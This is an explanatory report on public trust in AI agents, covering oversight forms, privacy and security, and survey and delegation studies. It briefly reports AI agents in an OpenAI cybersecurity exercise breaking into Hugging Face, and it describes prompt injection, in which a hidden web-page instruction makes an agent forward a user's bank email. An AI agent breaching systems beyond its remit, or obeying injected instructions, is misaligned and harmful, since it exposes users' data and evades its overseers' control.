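# Public trust in AI agents, and what human oversight and data security do for it

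## What does it mean to trust an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out several steps towards a goal and takes actions, such as making a payment or sending a message, as well as giving answers. Most agents on sale today combine a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with tools like a web browser, a mailbox or a payment service. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found that 24 had come out or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. Nobody has settled exactly which systems count as agents. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, describes agents by what they can reach and change and by how much they may decide for themselves, two properties that can vary separately.

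### Answering and acting

Suppose a parent wants a week by the sea for a family of four. A chatbot can suggest resorts and explain baggage rules, but the parent does the booking. An agent with access to the parent's email, calendar and card can also make the booking. It finds a free week in the calendar and the passport numbers in an old email, compares flights and hotels, pays, and sends the grandparents the dates. If a chatbot gets the school holidays wrong, the parent has a chance to notice before spending anything, whereas an agent that makes the same mistake may already have bought four tickets for a week in term time. Staufer and colleagues write that chatbots often do harm through a person who acts on their output, while agents can do it directly. A single chat window may now offer both, so a user may not foresee which request will end in a purchase.

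Delegation means handing an agent a task, a decision or the power to act. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) distinguish delegation from taking advice, and note that most earlier research on trust in AI studied people who took advice from AI but made the decisions themselves. Findings from that research may not apply to people who delegate.

The parent also depends on the organisations behind the software. A developer builds the agent, and a deployer puts it to use with customers, citizens or staff. A travel company that offers the agent in its app is the deployer. It may have bought the agent from a specialist firm, which in turn rents the language model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider". Under the European Commission's *Article 3* text, a company is also a provider if it has a system developed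 and puts it into service under its own name, so a travel company with its own branded agent can be both provider and deployer. The parent is neither, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

No one in this chain sees all of it. Staufer and colleagues observe that when a business builds its agent on another company's platform, the platform company cannot anticipate every setting in which the agent will run, and the business cannot inspect the underlying model. So a parent who says "I trust it" might mean the software, the travel company whose name is on the app, or the model's maker, and could reasonably trust one of them and not the others.

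### Trust, and whether the agent deserves it

The most widely used definition of trust concerns people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what somebody else does, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. Being vulnerable means having something to lose, as a parent does when they let an AI agent pay with a real card, but not when they only try a demonstration, however warmly they speak of it.

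Oversight may lead more people to use an AI agent without making them trust it more. Mayer and colleagues point out that people often cooperate without trusting each other, because some outside control has removed the risk. For example, an employee will work with a colleague they distrust if a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Similarly, a parent who must approve each payment an agent makes has less at stake and needs less trust. If more parents use the agent once it has an "approve" button, the increase doesn't show whether the button raised their trust or made trust less necessary.

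Trust is separate from the qualities that make someone worth trusting, which Mayer and colleagues reduce from a long list to three: ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is competence in a particular area, so an agent that is excellent at finding fares may be poor at reading visa rules. Integrity is keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable, such as never buying a non-refundable ticket without asking. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive. Each can be present without the others. People also differ in how readily they trust others, so two parents with identical information about the agent may still disagree about giving it the card.

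This may not fit software, since Mayer and colleagues were describing trust in another party that the truster sees as acting with a will of its own. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) adapted the three qualities to machines. Ability becomes performance, meaning what the system does and how reliably. Integrity becomes process, meaning how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Benevolence becomes purpose, meaning why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that. This last change fits a commercial agent least well, because software has no goodwill towards a family, so the question becomes whether the companies behind it do. A highly competent agent can still put the travel company's interests ahead of the parent's, for example by listing first the hotels that pay the company a higher commission.

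Lee and See also describe calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how reliable the system is. Trusting a system beyond what it can do, or overtrust, leads to misuse. They cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in after its automated navigation malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Distrust, or trusting a system less than its abilities warrant, leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Trust should also be calibrated separately for each task. If the booking agent nearly always finds the cheapest fare but misreads visa rules one time in five, a single level of trust would be wrong for one of the two jobs. A sensible parent would let it choose the fare but check the visa rules themselves. A rise in public trust is therefore good news only if the agents are reliable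 enough to deserve it.

Trustworthiness, then, is the set of qualities that make trust deserved, and it belongs to the agent and the companies behind it. Trust belongs to the person. Use is behaviour, and acceptance is a readiness to see the system in use, by oneself or by others. It is easy to run these together, and surveys often do, but any of them can occur without the rest:

- The agent may have an excellent record with thousands of families, and a parent who has never heard of it neither trusts it nor uses it.
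- A parent may hand over the card after seeing a slick advertisement, though the agent has had no serious testing. That is trust without trustworthiness.
- An employee may book every work trip through the agent because the company has closed the other route. Mayer and colleagues list a lack of alternatives among the reasons people cooperate without trust.
- A parent may trust the agent and still not use it, because setting it up takes longer than booking the trip. Lee and See give this reason for the gap between trust and reliance: the effort of engaging a system can outweigh its benefit.
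- Someone may have no objection to the neighbours' booking this way, and no wish to do so. That is acceptance, with nothing at stake.

### Four forms of human oversight

Human oversight is any arrangement that lets a person approve, watch, correct, stop or review what an AI system does. The popular phrase "human in the loop" does not specify which of these the person can do. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists seven positions for that person, from setting the goal to investigating an incident, each with different information and a different workload. For an ordinary user or deployer, four forms of oversight cover most cases, and they differ in when the person acts and what happens if the person does nothing.

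**Approval before each action.** The agent finds the flights, shows the parent the price and waits for approval before buying. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls this a gate, because the process produces no result without the person's contribution. IMDA recommends approval for high-stakes or irreversible steps, such as payments, permanent deletions and outgoing messages. If the agent asks only after buying the tickets, it has notified the parent but given them no control over the purchase.

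**Live monitoring with a stop button** lets the parent watch the agent click through the airline's site and halt it. Baum and Laux class this as a switch, because the process runs by default and the person can interrupt it. The difference from a gate is easy to miss on a screen. "Shall I pay?" is a gate, and "I will pay in ten minutes unless you object" is a switch. If the parent is driving and misses the message, the agent books nothing under the gate but completes the booking under the switch. Of the 30 products Staufer and colleagues examined, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, and five offered a mode for watching critical actions live. Four had no documented stop control despite running on their own.

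**Limits set in advance.** Before the agent starts, the parent writes down that the trip must cost under $3,000, that fares must be refundable, and that the agent may email only the grandparents. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that agents need this form of oversight because the other forms stop working as the agent's workload grows. They describe an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. If she reviews every item, she might as well do the job herself, but if she looks only at broad patterns, she misses the confidential draft that went to a journalist. They propose that she set rules, values and conditions under which the agent must refer a decision to her, and revise them as she learns how the agent applies them. They acknowledge that this can also fail. The person may specify the wrong limits,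 as when the parent forgets to rule out a nine-hour layover with a toddler. The system may also translate the limits badly or break them, and the later inspection may miss the problem.

**Review afterwards** means that the parent, or someone at the travel company, reads the log of what the agent did. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors do this with transcripts of students' exchanges with an AI and give structured feedback on its answers. Such review can improve the next answer or trip, but it can't reverse the purchase of a non-refundable ticket unless the deployer has also built in a way to undo it.

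In practice people mix these. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers who work with agents. They found control in advance, live monitoring and later review, much as above, but instead of step-by-step approval they found joint planning, in which the developer and the agent work out a plan before the agent carries it out. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large company as the researchers, and all were experienced at using agents, so the mix may look quite different among parents booking holidays. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve every action once agents work through long chains of them, and recommends that deployers match the form of oversight to each action's risk and reversibility. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026)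 adds that a step awaiting approval should hold up only the steps that depend on it. While the user decides whether to approve the flights, for example, the agent can keep comparing restaurants, but it should not book a hotel for those dates.

In the European Commission's text of the AI Act, *Article 14* requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, override it, stop it safely and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. High-risk uses include screening job applicants but not booking a holiday. *Article 14* does not apply to any high-risk use until December 2027 at the earliest.

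### Data security and privacy

To book the trip, the agent needs access to the calendar, the mailbox and a payment card. The calendar shows when the house will be empty and who has a hospital appointment. The mailbox holds passport scans, bank letters and things other people have shared in confidence, and the card lets the agent spend money. Two different things can go wrong with this access, and people often use one word for both.

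Data security is the protection of data against theft, leaks and unauthorised use. For agents, this includes protection against a new kind of attack called prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content that an agent reads make it act against its user's wishes. A hotel's web page might contain an instruction, invisible to the parent, for any visiting agent to forward the latest bank email to a stranger. Staufer and colleagues record that in 2025 security researchers found flaws of this kind in Comet, a browser agent from the company Perplexity. Text on a malicious page could run as a command, and other attacks could extract data from services connected to the browser.

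Privacy is a person's say over who collects and uses their data, and for what purpose. If the travel company stores everything securely but uses the calendar to work out that the family has a new baby, then sells that information to advertisers, the parent has lost privacy without any security breach. Whether sharing is acceptable depends on the setting. A parent would gladly have the agent tell the airline about a child's nut allergy, but would object if an insurer received the same information. Wheeler and colleagues measured privacy concern by asking about sharing with third parties and the profiling of preferences, so their results are weak evidence about fear of hackers. Some measures protect both privacy and security, such as letting the agent open only emails about travel, but encryption and strong passwords do not stop a company from looking at data it is entitled to see.

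### How surveys measure trust

Trust is an attitude, so researchers mostly have to ask people about it. They may ask how much someone trusts AI, what they expect of it, or how willing they would be to depend on it with something at stake. Only the last question comes close to Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust, and the choice of wording can change the result. Wheeler and colleagues asked about specific tasks rather than "AI in general", which is vague. They gave 289 US adults short scenarios, such as booking travel, from a set of 45 across nine areas of life. For each scenario, respondents rated their trust in an AI agent, in a human worker and in a team of both. The human ratings help interpret the AI ratings, because a middling score for an AI travel agent means something different if a human travel agent scores no better. The scenarios were hypothetical, so respondents had no money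 at risk.

Who answers a survey matters just as much. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. A polling organisation might, for example, draw home addresses at random and write to them. Because the chances are known, statisticians can estimate the likely size of the error due to chance. An opt-in panel consists of people who volunteered to take online surveys, usually for a reward. Pollsters can weight the panel to match the population on age, sex and education, but weighting corrects only for what they have measured. People who take online surveys for rewards may be more comfortable handing tasks to software than others of the same age, sex and education. Not all online surveys are opt-in, since some panels recruit by post from random addresses. Many surveys about agents are also commissioned surveys, meaning that an organisation with a commercial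 interest in the subject paid for them. Academic studies have limits too. Wheeler and colleagues recruited only people with prior AI experience, so their averages do not represent the public as a whole.

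## How much does the public trust AI?

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, report that 46% of people across 47 countries are willing to trust AI systems. They ran the survey at the University of Melbourne with partial funding from KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm. The survey is a good starting point because it covers many countries and its questions come close to the definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. More recent US polls use "trust" to mean several different things, and the share of people who give the trusting answer ranges from 5% to 46%.

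### The Melbourne survey

Between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, 48,340 adults completed the survey online, a little over 1,000 in each country. They came from panels run by Dynata, a company that recruits people to take surveys. The researchers matched each national sample to official statistics on age, gender and region, and call the panels representative. But the panels are opt-in, not probability samples, so people who avoid computers had little chance of taking part.

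The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to one of four subjects: generative AI such as ChatGPT, AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients, AI that helps managers hire and promote, or AI systems in general. None of the four was an agent. Respondents then rated how willing they were to rely on the system's output, to share information about themselves so that it could do something for them, and to trust it. The 46% includes everyone who was at least "somewhat willing" on a seven-point scale. Another 35% were unwilling, and 19% were neither willing nor unwilling. The report's headline figure, that 54% of people are "wary" of trusting AI, combines these last two groups.

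Trust varied with the use, from 52% for AI in healthcare to 42% for AI in hiring and promotion. More people believed that AI systems produce accurate and helpful output (65%) than believed that they are safe, secure and ethical (52%). Many people evidently use or accept AI without being willing to trust it, since 66% deliberately used AI tools at least every few months and 72% accepted the use of AI at least moderately. Only 33% accepted it highly or completely.

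Each country contributes about the same number of respondents, so Latvia counts for as much as India, and the 46% figure is not the share of the world's population that trusts AI. It is roughly the average of 57% in the 17 emerging economies and 39% in the 30 advanced ones, weighted by the number of countries in each group. Including a few more European countries would have lowered it. Weighting by population would have raised it, because India (76%) and China (68%) are both near the top.

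### Whether trust fell after ChatGPT

The Melbourne team had asked people in 17 countries some of the same questions in late 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the 2024 survey, the share willing to rely on AI systems had dropped from 52% to 43%, and the share who saw the systems as trustworthy had dropped from 63% to 56%. The share who felt worried had risen from 49% to 62%. The 43% differs from the 46% because it covers willingness to rely on AI but not to share information with it, and it leaves out generative AI, which the 2022 survey did not ask about.

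Willingness to rely on AI fell in 12 of the 17 countries, most steeply in Japan, where it dropped from 43% to 21% of respondents. These percentages somewhat exaggerate the change, because a person who moves one step, from "somewhat willing" to "neither", is no longer counted as willing. On the seven-point scale, the average fell from 4.0 to 3.3 in Japan and from 4.3 to 4.0 across all 17 countries. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people who had used the new tools had learned their limits and become more careful. That may be right, but the team surveyed different people each time, so it could not check whether the new users were the ones who had become less willing.

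Another series of surveys found that public opinion of AI improved. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of AI statistics from a Stanford University institute, includes annual surveys by the polling company Ipsos, which questioned 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025. The share who agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52% in 2022 to 55% in 2024 and 59% in 2025. In the Melbourne data, by contrast, the share who thought AI's benefits outweigh its risks fell from 50% to 41% between 2022 and 2024. Ipsos also recorded a rise of 12 points in Germany and 10 in France between 2022 and 2025, whereas Melbourne's average scores fell in both countries.

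Some of the difference between the two series must come from the questions. Ipsos asks people whether they agree with a favourable statement about AI products and services. Melbourne asked people to weigh the benefits of AI against its risks, and two-thirds of its respondents in this comparison had medicine or hiring in mind. Ipsos has also changed its list of countries over the years. Both series show growing unease. In the Ipsos surveys, the share of people who said AI products make them nervous rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2025. The evidence that people became more worried about AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that they came to trust it less.

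### Rising use and level confidence in the United States

The National AI Opinion Monitor, led by researchers at Rutgers University in New Jersey, has tracked American opinion on AI since late 2024. Its latest results, published in *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, come from 5,154 adults who answered online between 5 July and 1 August 2026. This was again not a probability sample, though the researchers set quotas and reweighted the answers to match the population.

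In November 2024, half of American adults had used at least one major AI tool. By July 2026, 72% had, and 27% used AI every day. The rise is unlikely to be due only to who joins online panels, because NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found a similar change in a probability panel, where the share of people who never use AI for personal activities fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. But in the latest Rutgers survey, only 46% of Americans were confident that AI will act in the public interest, barely different from late 2024. Even among daily users, 48% described themselves as worried about AI, compared with half of all adults.

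Using AI also doesn't seem to teach people much about it. The Rutgers researchers asked respondents to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48%, roughly what guessing would produce if everyone answered every item. Daily users scored 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics of how AI works. So if trust grows with use, that is poor evidence that people are getting better at judging how much to trust AI.

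Americans were much firmer about decisions with serious consequences. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide unsupervised who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% said AI should have no part in it. More people would let AI assist than decide alone, with 34% in favour for hiring and 26% for parole. These answers don't apply directly to agents, because in all these cases an institution uses AI to judge somebody, whereas a booking agent acts on behalf of its user.

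### Why the two figures of 46% differ

The Melbourne and Rutgers results are both 46%, but they measure different things, so they don't confirm each other. Melbourne asked whether people would be willing to rely on an AI system's output or give it their information. Rutgers asked whether people expect AI to serve the public interest. Someone could be happy to let AI plan a holiday and still think it will mostly enrich a few companies, or believe that AI will cure diseases and still refuse to give it access to their email.

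The surveys also covered different populations. Melbourne's 46% is an average over 47 countries, and its figure for the United States alone was 41%. The Melbourne survey also included a question closer to the Rutgers one, about confidence in various organisations to develop and use AI in the public's best interests. In advanced economies, 78% or more had at least moderate confidence in universities, research institutions and healthcare organisations, compared with 64% for big technology companies and 58% for their government. When a question asks only whether "AI" will act in the public interest, respondents may have different organisations in mind.

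The wording of a question can affect how much distrust a poll finds, even when the same company polls the same public. YouGov, a commercial pollster, found in December 2025 that 41% of Americans distrusted AI. Its *Most Americans say artificial intelligence will reduce number of jobs in US* (2026) reports that 58% trusted AI "not much" or "not at all" in February 2026. Opinion probably did not move by 17 points that quickly. In December, more than half of respondents neither trusted AI a lot nor expressed distrust, while in February all but a few expressed either trust or distrust.

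Other pollsters asked about trust in different things. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked in March how often people can trust AI-generated information, and Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026) gives the result for the poll's 1,397 respondents. Gallup, working with Bentley University, asked about trust in businesses that use AI, as Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports. Ipsos asked about trust in the government to regulate AI. The table compares the American answers.

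| Source and date | What Americans rated | Share giving the trusting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rutgers University, July 2026 | AI acting in the public interest | 46% confident |
| Gillespie and colleagues, 2024–25 | Relying on AI and sharing information with it | 41% at least somewhat willing |
| YouGov, February 2026 | AI, with no use named | 35% a fair amount or more |
| Stanford HAI, from Ipsos, 2025 | The US government regulating AI responsibly | 31% |
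| Semafor, from Gallup, 2026 | Businesses using AI responsibly | 27% |
| Texas Scorecard, from Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Information that AI generates | At most 24% "most" or "almost all" of the time |
| YouGov, December 2025 | AI, with no use named | 5% "a lot" |

None of these figures is the true level of trust. A company could cite the first row to argue that Americans are becoming more accepting of AI, or the last row to sell products meant to reassure people about it.

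### Country, age and party

The gap in trust between emerging and advanced economies is the largest pattern in the Melbourne data, but the samples probably inflate it. In the Indian sample, 87% of respondents had a university degree, and in the Nigerian sample 78% did, far above the share in either population. Across all countries, 52% of graduates were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% of everyone else. Gillespie and colleagues found that the gap between the two groups of countries remained after they adjusted for age and education. Stanford HAI still cautions that the Nigerian respondents were unusually urban and educated. Statistical adjustment cannot recover the opinions of villagers who never join an online panel, so the 79% recorded for Nigeria is more representative of its connected middle class than of the country as a whole.

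National wealth cannot fully explain differences in trust. Finland and Norway are both rich Nordic countries with good schools, yet Finland had the lowest trust of all, at 25%, while more than half of respondents in Norway were willing to trust AI. Norwegians were more likely to have had some training in AI and were more satisfied with the rules that govern it. This may partly explain their higher trust, or people who like AI may seek out training and find less fault with the rules.

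In the Melbourne survey, younger people were more willing to trust AI (51% of those aged 18 to 34, against 38% of those aged 55 and over). Income made a bigger difference (69% of high earners, 32% of low earners), and men and women did not differ. But young Americans have since become the most pessimistic age group about AI's effects. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier and 27% in 2024. Among all adults the figure was nearly four in ten. Both findings can be true, since a student may rely on a chatbot for essays and still expect AI to take the job they are studying for. The surveys are also hard to compare directly, because they come from different years and Melbourne's age figures pool 47 countries. Some of the difference may be a real change of mind among young Americans since 2024.

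Overall confidence in AI looks stable in the United States because Democrats and Republicans have moved in opposite directions. In the Rutgers University survey in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By summer 2026, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, and people may partly be judging who is in charge of AI policy, but the survey cannot test that. Most people in both parties want strict regulation of AI (62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans).

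### Polls after the break-ins of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity exercise broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to an account published the following month by the independent evaluator METR. The break-in might be expected to damage trust in agents. The Rutgers survey also ran in July, so its respondents include both people who had heard the news and people who had not. A later survey by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago research institute NORC, is a cleaner test. The center interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel on 24–28 September 2026, with a margin of error of plus or minus 2.9 percentage points.

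Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) provides a baseline from a survey of 5,119 adults, also from a probability panel, on 17–23 February. In that survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), and the one-point difference is too small to be meaningful.

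The match may be partly luck. In the Pew survey, 16% of respondents were "not sure", while the AP-NORC results leave room for almost none. Three-quarters of the Pew respondents who gave a view said "too quickly", so one could argue that concern actually fell. More likely, people who would have told Pew they were unsure chose "about right" in the AP-NORC poll. That answer rose from 19% to 27%, the September figure given in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Other polls vary by more than this without any break-in to explain it. YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) notes that 71% said AI was moving too fast in an early May poll, and an earlier Fox News poll of registered voters found six in ten.

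So there is no sign of a surge in concern after the break-ins, though they may still have affected trust. People who already thought AI was moving too fast couldn't report that they now felt this more strongly, and the question was about the speed of development rather than trust in agents. AP-NORC did find that about eight in ten adults say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but a single reading can't show a change. Even a clear shift would have been hard to attribute to the break-ins, because by September, as Ortutay and Sanders point out, the leaders of AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown.

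Party differences may have widened over the same months. In the YouGov poll of 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said that AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the corresponding figures were 76% and 54%. The pollsters and questions again differed, so the results suggest at most that any movement among Republicans was towards being more relaxed about AI.

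### What goes with trust

Gillespie and colleagues also tried to work out which beliefs go with trust. They used structural equation modelling, a technique that estimates several regression equations at once and treats each belief as a hidden quantity that shows itself through several survey answers. Their model has four beliefs that predict trust, and trust in turn predicts acceptance:

- **Institutional safeguards and confidence**: that current laws and rules are enough to make AI safe, and that organisations will use AI in the public's interest.
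- **Expected benefits**: that AI will save time, widen access to services, cut costs and so on.
- **AI literacy**: feeling informed about AI and able to use it, together with training and a short test of whether people know which common technologies use AI.
- **Perceived risk**: concern about hacking, job losses, misinformation and other harms.

Institutional beliefs had the strongest link with trust, with a coefficient of .62, compared with .23 for expected benefits, .11 for literacy and −.08 for perceived risk. These coefficients are standardised, meaning that every variable is measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely answers spread around the average. If two people have the same expected benefits, literacy and perceived risk, but one is a standard deviation more satisfied with the institutions, the model predicts that this person's trust will be .62 of a standard deviation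 higher.

Multiplying standardised coefficients along a chain also gives the size of an indirect link. The path from institutional beliefs to trust is .62 and the path from trust to acceptance is .43, so the indirect link between institutional beliefs and acceptance is .62 × .43, or .27. Adding the direct link of .17, which bypasses trust, gives a total of .44. The same calculation for the other beliefs gives the following.

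| Belief | Link with trust | Link with acceptance through trust | Direct link with acceptance | Total link with acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional safeguards and confidence | .62 | .27 | .17 | .44 |
| Expected benefits | .23 | .10 | .22 | .32 |
| AI literacy | .11 | .05 | .12 | .17 |
| Perceived risk | −.08 | −.03 | −.05 | −.08 |

Institutions matter nearly three times as much as benefits do for trust, but only about 1.4 times as much for acceptance. Most of the link between benefits and acceptance doesn't pass through trust. This is consistent with the large number of people who use AI because it is handy but would hesitate to say they trust it.

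Concern about AI's risks could be lowering everyone's trust even though its coefficient is tiny. The concern is so widespread, at 79% in advanced economies and 78% in emerging ones, that it does little to distinguish people who trust AI from those who don't. The literacy figure also needs care, because it rests largely on how well people say they understand AI, and the Rutgers quiz suggests that such claims have little to do with what they know.

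A bigger difficulty is that respondents answered all the questions in one sitting, so the survey can't show whether the four beliefs lead to trust. People who already trust AI may conclude that the rules must be adequate, or a generally trusting temperament may explain both the trust and the belief. The report's main text calls the four beliefs "drivers" and refers to their "influence", but its appendix says that nobody should infer causes from this kind of data.

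I would be less concerned about this if the institutional measure were clearly distinct from trust.

Some of the beliefs the model uses to predict trust overlap with trust itself, so a high coefficient partly reflects that overlap. One survey item asks whether there are enough safeguards to make the respondent "feel comfortable" with the use of AI, which is very close to asking whether they trust it. Another asks whether the law helps to make AI safe, while the model's measure of trust includes the belief that AI systems are "safe and secure to use". Confidence that organisations will use AI for the public good resembles benevolence, which Mayer and colleagues count as part of trustworthiness. The four beliefs and the background variables explain 79% of the variation in trust, which is high for a survey of attitudes.

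Respondents were also probably not judging actual laws, since 83% did not know of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country. People in countries under the EU's AI Act were no more satisfied with regulation than people in other advanced economies, although the survey took place before the Act's first obligations applied. For most respondents, "current regulation is adequate" probably meant something closer to a general feeling that someone was dealing with the issue.

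The model fits the changes between 2022 and 2024 poorly, though this is only a rough check. Average satisfaction with safeguards stayed at 4.0 on the seven-point scale while willingness to rely on AI fell. Both fell in Germany, as the model would predict. In Japan, satisfaction with safeguards rose slightly, from 3.3 to 3.5, while willingness to rely on AI dropped sharply. In South Korea, satisfaction rose from 3.4 to 4.0 while willingness did not change. The comparison leaves out confidence in organisations, the other half of the institutional measure, so it cannot refute the model. But it gives a deployer little reason to expect that a new safeguard will raise trust by nearly as much as the .62 seems to imply.

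## What will people let an AI agent do for them?

People who already use AI would let an agent do a good part of the work on many everyday tasks, but many of them want to check the result or approve the last step. This is the broad finding of several academic studies from 2025 and 2026 in which researchers asked people directly about delegation. Because the studies are small or rely on people unusually comfortable with AI, they show which tasks people would hand over first more reliably than how much the public as a whole would hand over.

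### Nine areas of life

Wheeler and colleagues covered the widest range of everyday tasks. Each of their 289 respondents rated one randomly chosen task from each of nine areas of life, which produced 2,601 ratings. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Answers ran from 0 ("none") through 2 ("a moderate amount") to 4 ("the entire amount").

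| Area of life | Two of the five tasks | Average answer (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking a trip; making a packing list | 2.40 |
| Communication | Scheduling appointments; translating | 2.37 |
| Learning | Practising a language; making flashcards | 2.26 |
| Household | Finding recipes; checking for gas leaks | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Cancelling subscriptions; tracking a budget | 2.07 |
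| Workplace | Reviewing job applicants; preparing expense claims | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Interpreting symptoms; planning workouts | 1.95 |
| Creative work | Drafting stories; editing video | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Keeping a journal; finding ways to cope with stress | 1.51 |

Eight of the nine averages lie within half a point of each other. The exception is mental health, where respondents wanted AI to do none of the task in 31.8% of ratings, compared with 10.4% for travel. People are more divided on personal finance than its middling average suggests. It had the third-highest share who would hand over everything (17.0%) and the second-highest share who would hand over nothing (18.7%). Across all tasks, 15.0% of answers were "the entire amount" and 16.0% were "none", so most answers were in between.

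Travel ranking first is weak evidence that people would give an agent their payment card. Only one of the five travel tasks was booking. The others were making a packing list, planning a commute, finding a restaurant and tracking a lost bag, none of which requires an agent to spend money. On average, fewer than 60 people rated each task, which Wheeler and colleagues considered too few to compare individual tasks. Respondents also had to assume that the AI could do the whole job, so those who doubted its ability might have set that doubt aside.

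People would not pay the most for help in the areas they would hand over most readily. The median offer for a one-off service was $5 for travel and $15 for workplace tasks, and nearly three in ten offers across all tasks were zero. Perhaps people readily delegate a task like making a packing list because little depends on it.

### What goes with wanting to delegate

Wheeler and colleagues found that how much of a task people wanted to delegate was most strongly linked to their trust in the agent for that task. Their regression accounted for each person having answered for about nine tasks. With the other factors held constant, respondents who trusted the agent one point more on a five-point scale scored 0.47 points higher on how much of the task they wanted it to do. People also wanted to delegate more if they had used AI for the task before (0.16), and slightly more for each extra point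 of expected financial savings (0.07). They wanted to delegate slightly less if they worried that life would become less fulfilling (−0.08 per point). Privacy concern had no separate link to delegation once the model included the other factors.

A person's general attitude to AI added almost nothing (0.03, not distinguishable from zero). A company that wants to know whether customers would let an agent handle their refunds should therefore ask about refunds, since asking whether they like AI will tell it little more. General attitude may still matter indirectly, because people who are keen on AI may trust an agent with refunds for that reason, and that effect then shows up in the model as part of the effect of trust. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since someone who badly wants to be rid of a chore may talk themselves into trusting an agent to do it.

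Respondents trusted a human worker (3.41 out of 5) more than an AI agent (3.02). A team of both scored 3.43, practically the same as the human alone and about 0.4 points higher than the AI alone.

### Bounded autonomy

Wheeler and colleagues call it "bounded autonomy" when the agent does much of the work but the person keeps the final say. The agent asks for approval only at important steps, such as payment, rather than before every action. One respondent wanted an AI to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Another wanted it to adjust a health routine by itself but let the respondent review major changes.

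Someone who wants to be there at the end can still want the agent to do nearly everything. In the regression, how much collaboration people thought a task needed was not linked to how much of it they wanted the AI to do.

It is harder to say how many people want this. The researchers asked everyone who wanted at least a little automation to describe how the AI should do the task, and sorted 2,156 usable answers. About two-thirds (66.2%) asked the AI to help, suggest or work alongside them, 48.0% asked it to carry out the task, and 25.6% asked for both. Only 8.8% explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for themselves. That is too few to support the paper's statement that participants "often" favoured bounded autonomy, but it is best read as a minimum, because the question did not mention approval and people who left it out may have taken it for granted.

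### High trust without full delegation

In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) made checking an explicit option. Their participants were 56 engineering students at the Politecnico di Milano, four-fifths of them in computer science. Each student watched seven short videos of people doing everyday things, such as folding a blanket or closing a book, and answered a question about the order of events. The student then saw an answer that supposedly came from an AI system, and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4. Some of these answers were the correct ones from the dataset, and others contained errors planted by the researchers.

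Finally, the student chose whether they would refuse the AI's help in summarising a similar video, use it but check the output independently, or leave the job to the AI. Students chose to check in 58.7% of the 392 trials, refused help in 29.1% and delegated fully in 12.2%.

Trust and delegation moved together. When a student's trust was one point higher than usual for them, the odds of choosing a more hands-off option were about 15 times as high, though with so few students the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 31. This is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, so a student with a 5% chance of delegating fully after one video would have about a 44% chance after a video that left them one point more trusting.

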